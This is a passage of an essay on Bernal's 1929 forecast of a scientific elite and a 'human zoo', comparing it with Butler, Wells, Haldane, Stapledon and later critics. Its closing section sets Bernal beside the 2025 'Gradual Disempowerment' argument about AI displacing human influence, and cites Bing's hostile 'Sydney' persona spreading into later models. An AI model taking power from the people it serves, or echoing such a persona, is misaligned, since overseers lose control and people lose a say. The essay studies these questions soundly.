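It is less clear that stagnation would bring the rulers down. A stagnant scientific class would still have means of keeping everyone else docile that no earlier aristocracy had. Russell gave more than one answer. *The Scientific Outlook* predicts that a world state would be stable if it lasted a generation, but also mentions war and falling birth rates as reasons a scientific civilization might not survive. *Science and Knowledge*, the Spectator's 1931 review of the book, quotes him as saying that the system must finally break down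 "either in an orgy of bloodshed or in the rediscovery of joy".

The Spectator's reviewer thought the whole forecast improbable in the short run. The reviewer argued that no education or eugenics then in prospect could produce or preserve such an elite, and that Marxist theory and communist practice were "set dead against such a class-divided society". The second objection also applies to Bernal, who expected scientists to become the government of a future Soviet state. The reviewer conceded that these objections might not matter in the long run, since nobody can say what people a thousand years from now will find endurable.

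### Huxley's version

Aldous Huxley depicts a similar method in his novel *Brave New World* (1932), but he intends readers to recoil from it. The novel's World State grows children in bottles, treats them chemically to fit them for one of five castes, and teaches them in their sleep to be glad of their caste. Adults have plenty of sex and entertainment, and a drug called soma for any remaining unhappiness. Papineau, in his *Preface* to a later edition of *The Scientific Outlook*, finds no evidence that Huxley borrowed directly from Russell, although the two moved in overlapping circles.

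Huxley's rulers solve both of Bernal's stability problems. They exile intelligent misfits to islands, where the misfits find one another more interesting than anyone or anything they left behind. They also restrict scientific research, because new discoveries would upset a society that already works. The Controller who explains this policy was once a promising physicist. Bernal assumed that a scientific state had to keep advancing or decline, but Huxley imagined one that had deliberately stopped and showed no sign of being about to fall. A novel can't prove that such a state would last, but this one describes a possibility that Bernal overlooked. The objection to the World State comes from John, an outsider who grew up on a reservation reading Shakespeare. He doesn't dispute that its citizens are happy, but he claims the right to be unhappy.

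### Why objection would come too late

Before the mechanizers can make anyone docile, they have to survive a period when people can still object. The outcome depends on whether their power grows faster than public revulsion. Bernal expects changes to come at shorter and shorter intervals, leaving people less time to adapt to each. The mechanizers would therefore be in most danger when change sped up suddenly, before they had gained much power from it.

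Bernal thought that a severe crisis in mechanical civilization might give its opponents an opening. A technical weakness could cause one, but he considered a failure to make the "secondary social adjustments" that new machinery requires a much more likely cause. Such a crisis might be closer than people supposed. He saw signs of it in the latest books by Huxley and D. H. Lawrence, and in Russell's writings, but could not tell whether these authors were predicting the end of an age or mourning one that had already gone. Each side, he wrote, must follow its own desires and accept that its opponent "may be as right as himself".

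If the mechanizers could engineer docility, they could reduce the public's revulsion directly instead of trying to outrun it. But that would require an advanced psychology, and Bernal thought the psychology of his day little better than Aristotle's physics. Surgeons might well be putting brains into cylinders before anyone knew how to make the public docile. Ordinary comfort would then have to keep people quiet through the most dangerous years, so Bernal's argument depends more on comfort than his phrase "perfect docility" suggests.

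Comfort might be enough to protect the scientists, because Bernal expects contented people to leave them alone until it is too late to stop them. By then the public would no longer understand the experiments well enough to judge them, and the scientists would have begun to leave the Earth. A revolt before they left could still succeed, but people who overthrew their scientific advisers would then have to run the systems that supply their food and comfort, after leaving that work to others for generations.

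## The human zoo and the other fates of ordinary people

Bernal sketches six possible futures for people who keep their natural bodies, some in no more than a sentence, and doesn't settle on one. The human zoo is one of the six. These futures are easy to confuse because ordinary people seem to live comfortably in most of them, but they differ in who survives, who makes the decisions and how much ordinary people know.

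| Outcome | Who survives | Who decides | What ordinary people know |
|---|---|---|---|
| A static idyll | The whole species, undivided | No separate ruling group | As much as anyone does |
| A contented majority beside the scientists | Everyone | Scientists, through advisory bodies | That experts run things, but not that their own freedom is only an appearance |
| A majority reduced in number | The altered and some of the unaltered | The altered | Unclear |
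| An Earth left to the old humanity | Both groups, living apart | On Earth, apparently the unaltered | Presumably that the others have gone |
| A human zoo | Both groups, living apart | The altered, who manage the Earth | Not the purpose they serve |
| A "curious relic" | The mechanized minds and perhaps a remnant of the original life | The mechanized minds | Perhaps nothing, because the change is so gradual |

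The idyll comes from the chapter on the devil, where a better psychology leaves people with no wish to do science. Nobody has lost power to anybody else and no group is keeping secrets, so the danger comes from outside humanity. Bernal suggests in the same chapter that human progress may reach a "definite culmination", or may already have reached it, and that humanity could then stay static "until it is destroyed by cosmic forces". He doesn't connect this with the idyll, but a species that had given up science would have no defence against such forces and no colonies in space that might survive.

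The majority would be better protected living alongside the scientists than in the human zoo. The scientists would still work for the public, keeping people fed and comfortable while doing their own research. In the zoo, ordinary people would instead serve the scientists' purposes.

The middle case is the one in which the altered leave the Earth. Bernal gives the old humanity "undisputed possession" of it, which suggests that the people there govern themselves. But the departing scientists ran the machine, and somebody has to run it after they go. They might leave behind technicians, automatic machinery, or a population that has to learn the work again. If people in space still controlled the food supply, possession of the Earth would give the old humanity little power.

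The chapter on the world contains a gentler version of the human zoo. Once most people live in the globes and the Earth no longer has to grow food for them all, Bernal thinks the Earth could return to a much more natural state for people "whose primary interest is in primitive nature". They would live there because they liked it, and could presumably leave.

The "curious relic" is the hardest of the six to interpret. It appears in the chapter on the flesh, before Bernal has discussed a divided humanity, and refers to "the heritage in the direct line of mankind", which he traces back to the first life on Earth. He may mean only the organic matter left in the mechanized minds. If he also means unaltered people, they have almost died out without anyone deciding to get rid of them. He says the change would be as important as the first appearance of life and might be "as gradual and imperceptible".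 A zoo could preserve such a relic, though Bernal never connects the two ideas.

### Reducing their numbers "in self-defense"

Just before describing the zoo, Bernal considers a much harsher outcome. If only the stupid and the stubborn stay unaltered, Bernal writes, the world may not have room for both them and the altered. The altered would then have to reduce the numbers of the unaltered "in self-defense" until the unaltered no longer seriously inconvenienced them.

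Bernal starts with self-defence as the reason for reducing the number of ordinary people and finishes with inconvenience, which is a very different reason. An attack might justify force, but a large population can inconvenience its neighbours just by using land. The altered could therefore go on reducing the population long after it had stopped threatening them.

The threat is also hard to identify. By Bernal's account, ordinary people would notice the change too late to resist it, and docile people would be even less dangerous. The culling makes most sense if ordinary people are not docile after all, or if the two types are competing for the same land and resources.

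Bernal doesn't say how the altered would reduce the number of ordinary people. They might kill people, but they might also limit births, since he has just imagined a time when authority controls the "quantity and quality of population". If each generation were half the size of the one before, 1.8 billion people would become about 56 million in five generations without any killing. That would take roughly 150 years, so a mechanized person who lived for three hundred could supervise the whole process.

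Moving into space offers what Bernal calls "a very convenient solution", because it removes the shortage of room. In the chapter on the world, he puts the Earth's share of the sun's energy at only one part in two billion, so the altered could leave the whole planet to ordinary people and give up almost nothing.

However, Bernal supposes that people will colonize space before or while humanity divides. If colonization came later and the altered first had to share the Earth with ordinary people for a few centuries, they might cull the population and then keep the survivors in the zoo. The zoo would not end population control either, since its managers would still have to decide how many people it should hold.

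Even with plenty of room in space, the Earth might not be safe for ever. Bernal expects the globes to compete for sunlight and asteroids as they multiply. Later, he thinks, people will turn the stars into "efficient heat engines" rather than let their energy go to waste. He makes no exception for the sun, and once people in space had reorganized it, the Earth would have daylight only for as long as they chose to provide it.

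### What the keepers would want

Bernal describes the zoo in two sentences. In the first, the inhabitants of space regard the old humanity "with a curious reverence". In the second, he says the world might become a zoo managed so intelligently that the people inside never realize they are kept "merely for the purposes of observation and experiment". SF Encyclopedia describes this Earth as a kind of reservation "under benevolent supervision". The reverence partly supports that description, but Bernal calls the management intelligent rather than benevolent, and "merely" implies that the keepers do not maintain the zoo for its inhabitants' sake.

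Reverence would be a weak protection in any case. In the chapter "Synthesis", Bernal predicts that mechanized people will almost certainly have conscious control of their feelings, and will bring on whichever feeling suits the task. A keeper whose reverence got in the way of an experiment could presumably turn it off.

The zoo's inhabitants do not know why they are there, but Bernal doesn't claim that they are unaware of the people in space. His globes would be hard to miss, since astronomers had known since 1898 of Eros, an asteroid about as wide as one globe. The first generations would also remember the scientists leaving. The keepers could let people on Earth know all this and hide only the observation and the experiments.

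Even so, the keepers would have trouble hiding the experiments if ships still travelled constantly between the globes and the Earth, as they do in the chapter on the world. Any traveller who knew could tell the people on the ground. The keepers would have to restrict travel or keep the secret from most of those living in space as well.

Bernal does not say what mechanized minds would hope to learn from ordinary people. They might want to understand themselves. He expects changes to the body to affect the mind unpredictably, so people who had never been changed would be a useful comparison. A compound mind could also run very long experiments on ordinary people, because Bernal thinks it could perceive events as slow as geological ages as movement. For example, it could introduce a religion on one continent, leave another alone, and compare the two after a thousand years.

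Bernal gives some reason to expect the keepers to lose interest. He predicts that "the acceptance, the appreciation, even the understanding of nature" will become less and less necessary as people replace their natural surroundings with ones they have designed, and unaltered humans would be among the last pieces of nature left. But he also expects future minds to devote much of their activity to understanding the universe, which could keep them interested in humans. Keepers who lost interest might leave the Earth to govern itself, which could be the best outcome for it, or they might decide that they had a better use for the planet.

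Observation alone need not hurt anyone, but experiments could do great harm. To find out how a society responds to famine, the keepers would have to cause one, or at least let one happen. Even testing a useful medicine might mean withholding it from some people for comparison. Having to stay hidden would restrain the keepers a little, since they could do nothing that was obviously the work of outsiders. But people already suffer crop failures, epidemics and wars, and would have no reason to suspect that somebody in space had arranged the latest one. Bernal thinks the zoo should please those who want "the good life on earth". For that to be true, the keepers would have to avoid most seriously harmful experiments, but he gives no rule against any of them.

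### Butler, Wells and Haldane

Other writers had already imagined humans living comfortably under the control of superior beings. In June 1863 The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius" by Samuel Butler, who later became known as a novelist. Butler argues, partly in fun, that machines are evolving much faster than animals and plants ever did, because people select the machines that are useful to them, much as nature selects among living things. He predicts that machines will in time succeed humans as the dominant race. A man will then be to a machine what a horse or a dog is to a man, and will probably be better off "under the beneficent rule of the machines" than in his present wild state.

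Butler expects machines to treat people kindly because they need people to build, feed and repair them. He argues that machines would suffer if humanity disappeared, much as people would suffer if they lost all their animals. He admits that this dependence might end if machines became able to reproduce by themselves. Butler closes the letter by calling for "war to the death" against every machine, and adds that if people cannot do without machines, their servitude has already begun. In *Erewhon*, his 1872 novel, a fictional author repeats the comparison with domestic animals and complains that many people seem willing to "acquiesce in so dishonourable a future".

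Butler's letter is closer than Bernal's essay to present concerns about artificial intelligence because its rulers are machines. Unlike the people in Bernal's zoo, Butler's humans know their position and work for a living. Bernal's keepers were once human, or replaced people who were, but they have less reason to be kind than Butler's machines because they need nobody's labour.

H. G. Wells came nearer to Bernal's dimorphism in The Time Machine (1895). His traveller reaches a distant future in which humanity has become two species. The small, beautiful, idle Eloi live above ground, while the Morlocks live below and look after the machinery. The traveller first supposes that the Eloi descend from capitalists and still rule, while the Morlocks descend from workers. He thinks the classes diverged as the rich closed off more of the land and intermarriage became rarer. Then he realizes that the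 Morlocks eat the Eloi and probably breed them. They also make the Eloi's clothes, perhaps out of an old habit of service.

Wells therefore described a divided species, with the comfortable half in the power of the other, more than thirty years before Bernal. But neither of his species is progressing. The Eloi have lost most of their intelligence, and the Morlocks keep the old machines running but, as far as the traveller can tell, discover nothing. The Eloi also know enough to be terrified of the dark, whereas Bernal's zoo depends on people suspecting nothing. The Morlocks eat the Eloi, while the zoo's keepers want information from the people they keep.

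The closest forerunner may be a story that Haldane published in 1927. In it, most people stay on Earth and devote themselves to personal relationships, art and music. Scientific discovery has largely stopped. A minority of a few hundred thousand begins breeding itself for life on Venus, where its descendants form a single super-organism, with a new sense that keeps every member under the influence of "the voice of the community". They lose the capacity for pity, and when the moon breaks up and destroys the Earth, they see no cause for great regret. The narrator mentions in passing that the last crew to arrive from Earth could no longer interbreed with the colonists, who therefore used them for experiments.

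Haldane's story has a happy Earth, a minority that leaves it, closely connected minds and even experiments on the older kind of human being. His colonists were changed by breeding rather than surgery, and they don't try to manage the Earth or deceive anyone living there. In his essay, Bernal mentions Haldane's predictions about heredity and artificial wombs, but not this story, Butler's letter or Wells's novel. He may well have read Haldane's story, but no acknowledgement shows that he borrowed from it.

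Bernal's own contribution is a zoo in which altered human beings manage an entire planet from space, hide their purpose from the people on it, and want only knowledge from them. None of these three earlier writers combined those elements.

### Stapledon's Great Brains

Soon after Bernal's essay appeared, Olaf Stapledon described a race of experimenters who also care only for knowledge, but he made their subjects' lives much worse. In his fictional history of the future, *Last and First Men* (London, 1930; New York, 1931), a human species called the Third Men sets out to create an enormous brain. The first successful one fills a concrete turret forty feet across and has an electric pump for a heart. It feels intense curiosity and almost nothing else. For relaxation it solves the problems of the society that looks after it, and people take its advice more and more often until it rules them.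 It then has some ten thousand similar brains built, which communicate by radio while the Third Men farm and manufacture for them.

This arrangement lasts until the Great Brains run out of new lines of research. They demand more work and less pleasure from their subjects, and order them to slaughter all useless animals. Most of the Third Men refuse, and the farmers cut off the food supply. The Brains respond with an army of people whose wills they control from a distance. The army kills all the other Third Men except a few specimens, which the Brains keep in cages.

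Stapledon thus depicts three of Bernal's outcomes in order. The majority first accepts its rulers, then is culled, and the survivors are kept captive for experiments. These captives understand their situation. The Brains drive some of them mad, and keep others alive with their brains spread out on a laboratory table. In thousands of years of experiments, the Brains learn almost nothing about how to improve their own tissue. But they gradually notice that the captives value love, art and bodily activity as clearly as the Brains value knowledge. They conclude that the fault lies in their own nature, and design a better balanced species to replace themselves.

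The resemblance to Bernal extends to anatomy. Both writers give the brain an artificial heart and lungs, eyes that connect to optical instruments, and a sense of smell and taste that works as a chemical test. Stapledon could have read the essay before he finished the novel, since he dated his preface July 1930. But in that preface he thanks several scientists and friends without mentioning Bernal. Seven years later, in *Star Maker*, he credits Bernal's "fascinating little book" with suggesting certain ideas about artificial planets, but doesn't mention zoos or giant brains. Since he thanked Bernal in 1937, he would probably have done so in 1930 if he had knowingly borrowed from him.

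After defeating the Third Men, the Great Brains exterminate every kind of animal that humans don't need to survive. They keep no specimens, because they have "already studied them through and through". Bernal's keepers could likewise learn all they wanted to know about ordinary people. Unless their reverence lasted, they would then need another reason to maintain the zoo, and Bernal doesn't give one.

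## Whether Bernal saw anything lost

Bernal never writes that the keepers of the human zoo wrong the people in it, or that anything valuable is lost when the scientists leave everyone else behind. He calls the arrangement a solution. Several sentences in the essay express unease, but mostly about the surgery or readers' expectations about the future, rather than the lives of unaltered people. The case that these people lose something rests mainly on his general views about what matters in life, which he does not apply to the zoo.

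### A solution for both sides

Right after describing the zoo, Bernal writes that it "should please both sides". The scientists would gain further knowledge and experience, and the humanists would have the good life they were looking for. The two sides are roughly the mechanizers and humanizers whose conflict he described two chapters earlier. He judges the zoo by whether it would settle that conflict, and by that standard it works.

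Bernal probably meant the remark sincerely, because he goes on to treat the zoo as a serious forecast and asks why it still disappoints. A reader might suspect irony, since he has just written that the inhabitants are there "merely" for observation and experiment. If he was sincere, he thought humanists would accept a good life for their descendants even though those descendants would not know why they had it. Many humanists would surely refuse, and he doesn't argue with them.

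Bernal's phrase about people "too stupid or too stubborn to change" sounds like a reason not to regret leaving them. It belongs to only one of the two descriptions of the split, and Bernal never chooses between them. But he uses this harsher description, without objecting to it, to introduce the possibility of extinction.

In the chapter on the devil, Bernal had described the same people much more warmly, as developing a "fully-balanced humanity" while the others grope unsteadily beyond it. He means balance as high praise, since in that chapter he wants psychology to produce a life that balances "a full adult sexuality" with activity in the world. By the last chapter, the healthiest people have become those left over. Bernal doesn't explain the change, but he may have assumed that the ablest people would all have joined the scientists by then.

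The warmer description also implies that mechanized people might lose their balance, and Bernal says so fairly openly in "Synthesis". He expects their sexual instincts to change beyond recognition, with some of that energy going into research and much more into art. He asks whether they will be emotional or rational, and admits he has very little to guide him. He can't tell whether the "comparative coldness" of intellectuals in his own day came from healthy development or from "dangerous perversion". His most explicit worries about losing something human are about the people who leave.

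### Distaste, terror and curiosity

The distaste Bernal admitted also concerned the surgery. He felt it while imagining the new bodies, which people in the zoo would not have. He discusses distaste as a force that could delay progress, not as evidence that the change would be bad. In "Synthesis", he predicts that "very sane reactionaries" will always urge people to stay in their natural state, which is usually just the stage of their own culture before the current one. By this reasoning, finding spectacles natural and an electrical eye monstrous reflects only the period in which a person was born.

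Bernal seems to concede more when he writes that ordinary people might one day become aware that "something important and terrifying had happened". People can only become aware of what is true, so the wording suggests that Bernal himself thought the change terrifying. He doesn't explain what would be terrifying about it, and his point in that sentence is that ordinary people would notice too late to act. But he evidently expects them to be content while they don't understand the change and frightened once they do. That makes it harder to believe that the zoo would please the humanists, because their side's contentment would depend on ignorance.

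Bernal is making a prediction when he says that the scientists' curiosity "may be stronger than their humanity", though the remark reads like a warning when quoted alone. He has just argued that scientists' solidarity with other people prevents a split, and he is explaining how that solidarity might give way. By "humanity" he seems to mean this fellow feeling. He does not say that scientists would be right to put curiosity first, and he says that curiosity might lead them into positions "they would never have chosen". The zoo's creators might therefore have rejected it if asked beforehand. Bernal could have counted this against the zoo, but he uses it only to show that the scientists' present attitudes won't necessarily prevent it.

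### Why the zoo "somehow" fails

After saying that the zoo should please both sides, Bernal adds that "somehow it fails", which is the closest he comes to rejecting it. He attributes the failure to the zoo being "possible and probable", when people do not really expect or want the probable. Even the least religious, he thinks, still hope for some *deus ex machina*, a superhuman event that will bring the universe to perfection or destruction without their help, so a future that follows from known causes disappoints them.

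This explanation has nothing to do with how the keepers treat the people in the zoo. It would apply equally to a future in which everyone had the operation, or one in which nobody did and governments improved the food supply. The objection would not apply to a stranger and more mysterious zoo, even if its keepers deceived the inhabitants in the same way.

Bernal may have misidentified the source of his own discomfort. He reports a feeling that the solution "somehow" fails, then explains it with a theory about religious expectations. A simpler explanation, which he doesn't consider, is that people dislike the thought of someone secretly keeping their descendants for experiments. At the start of the chapter, he suggests that disbelief in his whole scheme may be well founded, because the scheme is less a fulfilment of humanity than a transformation of it. This comes closer to naming a loss,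 since a transformed humanity may never fulfil the hopes that people have now. But here too he doesn't pursue the objection. He gives the scheme an even chance of happening and leaves open whether anyone should want it.

At the end of the essay, Bernal observes that people's unworldly hopes have built a material civilization, and that people can now begin to foresee the results of their actions. He then asks whether they will turn away from a future that "offends the very nature of our earliest desires", or whether knowing their new powers will be enough to change those desires. He leaves the question open, but it at least shows that he thought the future he had described would offend something deep in people.

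Bernal's opening distinction between desire and fate also bears on this question. In the first chapter, he hopes that the scientist's desires and the course of events "may grow more and more into harmony". His rule that a forecaster must put his own wishes aside helps explain why he passes so few moral judgements on the zoo, so his silence is weak evidence that he approved. But he does make a judgement when he says that the zoo should please people, and the rule does not explain why.

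In *The Man of the Future*, published in the Taranaki Daily News in December 1929, a reviewer asked whether Bernal, as a man, wanted the future he described, and if so, why. He thought Bernal could get around how repulsive this future was only by assuming that future man would become more and more able to want "his own grim handiwork". This is a good objection, because if people will come to want whatever future they get, their wanting it does not show that it was worth bringing about. The reviewer was thinking of the mechanized minds and didn't mention the zoo, but his point applies there too, because its inhabitants would be content with a life that somebody else had arranged.

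### Happiness and daring

Bernal says more about his values in "Synthesis", where he discusses what would happen if people could directly control their feelings. He thinks this would be "excessively dangerous" for human beings as they are now, because most would probably be content to stay in more or less ecstatic happiness. The man of the future, however, "will probably have discovered that happiness is not an end of life". Since people can only discover what is true, Bernal presumably believed this too.

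At the end of the same chapter, Bernal says he values daring and experimentation instead, calling them "really the essential quality of life." He admits that his programme must look pointless from the present, but doubts that an educated Athenian would have thought modern civilization a worthy culmination of his efforts either. In his view, people seek a future they desire, change in achieving it, and then desire something new. Life grows stale only when this development stops. It never becomes safe, because people who know more will want more and dare more, and will risk their own destruction.

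By this standard, the comfort of the people on Earth cannot justify the zoo. They would be happy, but Bernal does not consider happiness an end of life, and they would apparently lack the quality he considers essential. They would take part in experiments only as subjects.

People in the zoo might still have some daring. Those who didn't know about the keepers could cross oceans, start religions or risk their careers on a scientific theory, and the risks would be real to them. The majority that Bernal's rulers make docile would have far less opportunity for this. The keepers would also have to stop any venture that might destroy the zoo or reveal its purpose, and a serious attempt to join the people in space could do either. Humanity on Earth could therefore no longer take the large risks that Bernal had in mind.

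Bernal never draws this conclusion. He may not have noticed it, or he may have thought that life as a whole had to keep daring and that it didn't matter if most people stopped. He writes about dangers to "the whole structure of humanity and its successors", and in his comparison with fish, evolution did not fail just because most fish stayed in the sea. If he believed this, the mechanized minds would do the daring, and he could consistently think the zoo both a good solution and a poor sort of life. This reading fits the essay better than the alternative, that every person or society needs to dare. On this reading, Bernal's view is also harsh, because it treats most people's lives as a side issue once somebody else is carrying development forward.

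In his first chapter, Bernal complains that even the more enlightened prophets let their imagination stop in "some static Utopia". Unaltered humans in the zoo would have a future of that kind, which he presumably would not have chosen for himself.

### What Bernal wrote later

Bernal reread the essay at the end of his career, for the 1970 reprint. In the foreword, dated November 1968, he says that he has "a great attachment" to the book, that it contains the seeds of many of his later ideas, and that it still seems valid to him. He updates it with nuclear power, space travel, the laser, the computer and the double helix structure of DNA. He does not mention the zoo, the split in humanity or the people left behind.

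Bernal was criticizing the closing chapters as forecasts when he said they "need most alteration". He adds that they need "real predictive power", and suggests that studies of animal behaviour should help to work out humanity's future from its origins. The zoo appears in the last of these chapters, but his remark doesn't show that he had second thoughts about it. The foreword doesn't mention the zoo. That omission doesn't prove much, because the foreword fills less than two pages, though he did pass up an easy opportunity to disown the idea.

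He had come closer to changing his mind thirty years earlier, when his essay *The Social Function of Science* (Bernal, 1938) gave ordinary people a much larger part in the future. The essay appeared a year before his book of the same name, and Teich (2006), in *J.D. Bernal as historian of science*, quotes several of the same sentences from the book's concluding chapter. Bernal predicts that science will stop being the discipline of a selected few and become "the common heritage of mankind". In 1929 he had expected scientists to grow apart from everyone else, but he now expected everyone to adopt their outlook and methods.

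Bernal also changed the role he gave to advice. In 1929, advice was how a few experts would come to govern a public that did not share their work. In the 1938 essay, he describes scientists who cooperate willingly, follow one another's advice rather than orders, and keep credit for their own achievements. He proposes this as a model for "all human action". People who advise one another can also question the advice, which a docile majority could not.

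In the same essay, Bernal comes closest in these writings to warning about comfort. He thinks nobody need do more than three or four hours of disagreeable work a day, but that removing hardship is only a beginning, and that science should also find "more active and harmonious ways of living". He adds that "the tragedy of mankind has too often lain in its very success" in getting what it thought it wanted. If he had applied that sentence to the zoo, he would have had reason to think its inhabitants could lose something while getting everything they asked for.

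Bernal still expected somebody to correct other people's wishes. In the 1938 essay, science is to determine which personal and social desires are real and which are fantastic, and to show people that some of their aims are false or impossible. Anyone who could settle these questions for everyone else would have great power over them. Bernal avoids the difficulty by assuming that science will belong to everyone, but he doesn't explain what happens before it does, or what happens if some people remain much better at it than others.

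Bernal never entirely gave up the idea of a scientific leadership. Rose and Rose describe his 1939 proposal for laboratory councils that included technicians as well as scientists, and for easier promotion from the lowest ranks. But they also say he shared earlier British socialists' belief in exceptional talent, and saw scientists and engineers as among society's leaders and planners. According to *World Problems*, a 1946 newspaper report of a talk at the Royal Institution, he wanted Britain to raise the share of its population working in science from between one and three per cent to five, ten or even twenty. The reporter described his vision as a civilization "controlled by scientists". Ten per cent was also the size of the class that, in 1929, he had thought might abandon humanity. Reaching the 1946 targets would open science to many more people but still leave most of the population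 outside it.

A later passage is colder than anything in the 1938 essay. In March 1966 a reviewer in The New York Review of Books quoted Bernal as suggesting that electronic brains might lead to a new step in cosmic evolution. An "organismal electronic complex" would transcend individual organisms and their societies, and might ultimately make the organisms that created it "superfluous". This is closer to artificial intelligence than the mechanized minds of 1929, who began as people and altered themselves. Bernal says only that this may happen, but he expresses no regret, and the reviewer found "a certain uncompromising callousness" in the passage.

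In the same review, Bernal's friend C. P. Snow gives a very different impression, remembering him as a generous, tender-hearted man who craved other people's happiness with unusual intensity. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a man can care a great deal about the people around him and still write about the end of their species as one more stage in evolution. Bernal himself had said that we care less about the distant future.

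### What readers have objected to

Bernal's critics have mostly attacked the mechanized bodies and the conquest of space, and have paid little attention to the people left on Earth. The pattern began in newspapers such as the Daily Herald, which McCray reports ran the headline "MEN WITH EARS UNDER LUNGS" in February 1929. The reviewer in the Taranaki Daily News wrote that the programme ended in "negation", because it gave up God, the soul, the Earth, the body and finally the individual mind. He wrote as though this would happen to everybody, and so did Rose and Rose, who summarize the book as a prediction that human beings would evolve into disembodied intelligences, and connect it with the way Bernal's archive leaves out his sexual life. Their criticism applies to the scientists but not to Bernal's majority, who keep their bodies and enjoy them.

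Fehlinger (2001), in *Re*, quotes a chapter called "The Obsolescence of Man" by the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who thought that Bernal was probably the first to suggest that machines might combine with people. Clarke noted that many people found this idea even more horrifying than the prospect that machines would replace them. By that measure, the unaltered humans in Bernal's zoo are spared the worse fate, since they are not combined with machines.

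*A Vision of the Future* (Callahan, 2015) reproduces a passage in which the philosopher John Gray uses Bernal to show how ideas from Gnosticism, an ancient religious movement that sought to free the spirit from the material world, run through modern science. Gray points to Bernal's hope that people would stop being biological organisms and eventually stop being separate individuals. A commenter on Callahan's page called this "a very perverse misreading". Gray's reading seems reasonable as an account of where the mechanized minds end up, possibly as light. It is much less convincing for the essay as a whole, because a Gnostic would hardly describe nine-tenths of humanity enjoying life in the flesh as a solution that should please everyone.

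The moral philosopher Mary Midgley saw a desire for power in visions like Bernal's. In *Science as Salvation* (1992), she quotes his prediction that people will invade the stars and reorganize them for their own purposes. *Pork Pie in the Sky*, an editorial on the book in the journal *Philosophy*, reports that she traced the errors of such writers partly to "a reckless appetite for power". In *Scientific Dreamers and Religious Speculation*, Gustafson (1993) quotes her more general complaint that these visions encourage contempt for earthly life and natural feeling. She thought this contempt did harm in the present, whether or not anyone ever reached the stars, because it gave people a distorted idea of what a human being is. Her criticism applies very well to Bernal's remark about the stupid and the stubborn, but less well to the zoo, whose keepers regard the old humanity with a kind of reverence,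 though they value it as something to study.

Midgley treats Bernal more gently in *The Idea of Salvation Through Science*, where she names him only in passing, among Marxist scientists who were at least willing to relate their science to larger questions. She directs her sharpest remarks at later physicists who imagined life filling the universe in order to store information. She replies, following Aristotle, that things are stored to be used, so storage cannot be the aim of everything. If asked what his keepers' observations are for, Bernal would probably answer that the keepers live to think, and that understanding needs no further purpose. That is a better answer than the physicists had, but it does not show that the keepers' understanding is worth the harm it might do to the people they experiment on.

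The French philosopher Rémi Brague places Bernal in a longer history in *The Kingdom of Man*, which appeared in English in 2018. Brague argues that the modern project of mastering nature eventually leads to the disappearance of the people pursuing it, because once they treat everything as material for making things, they have no reason to exempt themselves. This closely describes the mechanized minds, who remake themselves until little or nothing of the original human being survives. Brague's argument could also cover the zoo, where some people have become material for others. But that is a different kind of loss, because the people in the zoo, unlike the mechanized minds, don't choose what happens to them.

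Freeman Dyson was far more sympathetic. In his 1972 lecture, he accepts that humanity might split, with one part following the technological path and the other "holding on as best it could" to older ways of living. He leaves out the zoo and doesn't discuss what the first group might do to the second. He disagrees with Bernal about psychology. He says Bernal hoped to defeat the devil with socialist organization and applied psychology, whereas he would rely on courage, common sense, good humour and other human qualities that have not changed since the Pilgrims sailed to Massachusetts in 1620. He wants people to keep these qualities intact for centuries.

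This objection to the programme also changes who gets to take part in the adventure. Dyson's settlers would live among giant trees on comets, in small communities beyond the reach of governments, and would still have recognizably human characters. Bernal gives the adventure to people who have altered themselves and leaves the others in comfort. If Dyson is right that old-fashioned virtues are enough for settling space, unaltered people would not need to stay behind, and there might be no separate population to put in a zoo.

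Dyson told his listeners that Bernal had called the chapter on the devil the least satisfactory part of the book. In the foreword, Bernal had actually called it the most important part and had criticized the closing chapters most strongly. Dyson's mistake would have drawn his listeners' attention away from Bernal's doubts about the chapters that contain the split and the zoo. Dyson ended by quoting Bernal's final question about desire and comparing it with what the Pilgrims' governor must have wondered as he watched the colony's children abandon their fathers' ways. Without the zoo, which comes just before it in the book, the question seems to be only about whether people will have the nerve to explore.

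The zoo troubled Pistelli (2018), who reviewed Verso's 2017 edition in *J. D. Bernal, The World, the Flesh, and the Devil*. He enjoyed the book's confidence and partly sympathized with McKenzie Wark's case, in the introduction, for a political left that can again sound hopeful about science. But he summarizes the ending as scientists taking political control and leaving for the stars while "psychoanalyzed bovine mankind" grazes on the Earth. This summary combines ideas that Bernal kept separate. Bernal feared that better psychology might make the whole species content, including scientists, and he expected scientific institutions to become the government gradually rather than seize power.

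Pistelli concludes that "no one party or guild", including his own, should have total control of this planet or any other. He objects to the keepers' power, and his objection would hold even if everyone in the zoo were happy and the keepers never harmed them. Bernal doesn't answer this objection in 1929, when he asks only whether each side would get what it wanted. Nine years later, he predicted that science would belong to everyone. That would have answered the objection, because no separate guild would have been left to act as keepers.

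## How far the picture matches gradual disempowerment by AI

Pistelli objected to any one guild having total control, but people could also lose control without a guild taking it from them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen as AI systems take over more human work, even if no system rebels and nobody plans the result. Power passes to AI systems in their account and to altered human beings in Bernal's essay, but the two accounts are more alike in how everyone else loses it.

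### Why institutions serve people

Economies, cultures and states give people a fair amount of what they want, and Kulveit and colleagues call a system aligned to the extent that it does so. People keep these systems aligned partly on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But institutions also need people's labour and thought, so an institution that lets people starve or drives them to revolt will eventually stop working. This influence, called implicit alignment, is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. Kulveit and colleagues think it probably matters more than deliberate influence, and that AI could remove it.

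In the economy, a customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, hauliers and baristas work for wages, and he can pay for it because he does paid work too. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to other jobs. AI could take over almost every kind of mental work, including the jobs that people would otherwise move into. Most money would then no longer go to people as wages, and producers would have less reason to make what people want. A company that insisted on human managers would lose business to one that didn't. Expecting the change would also speed it up, because few people will train for years for a job that seems about to disappear.

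Ideas and customs have also needed people to survive. A belief that badly harmed its followers tended to die out with them, which limited how harmful a culture could become. That limit weakens if AI systems write, choose and increasingly consume culture. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example in "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their exchanges with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. Sydney did little harm, but it lasted partly because machines reproduce it easily.

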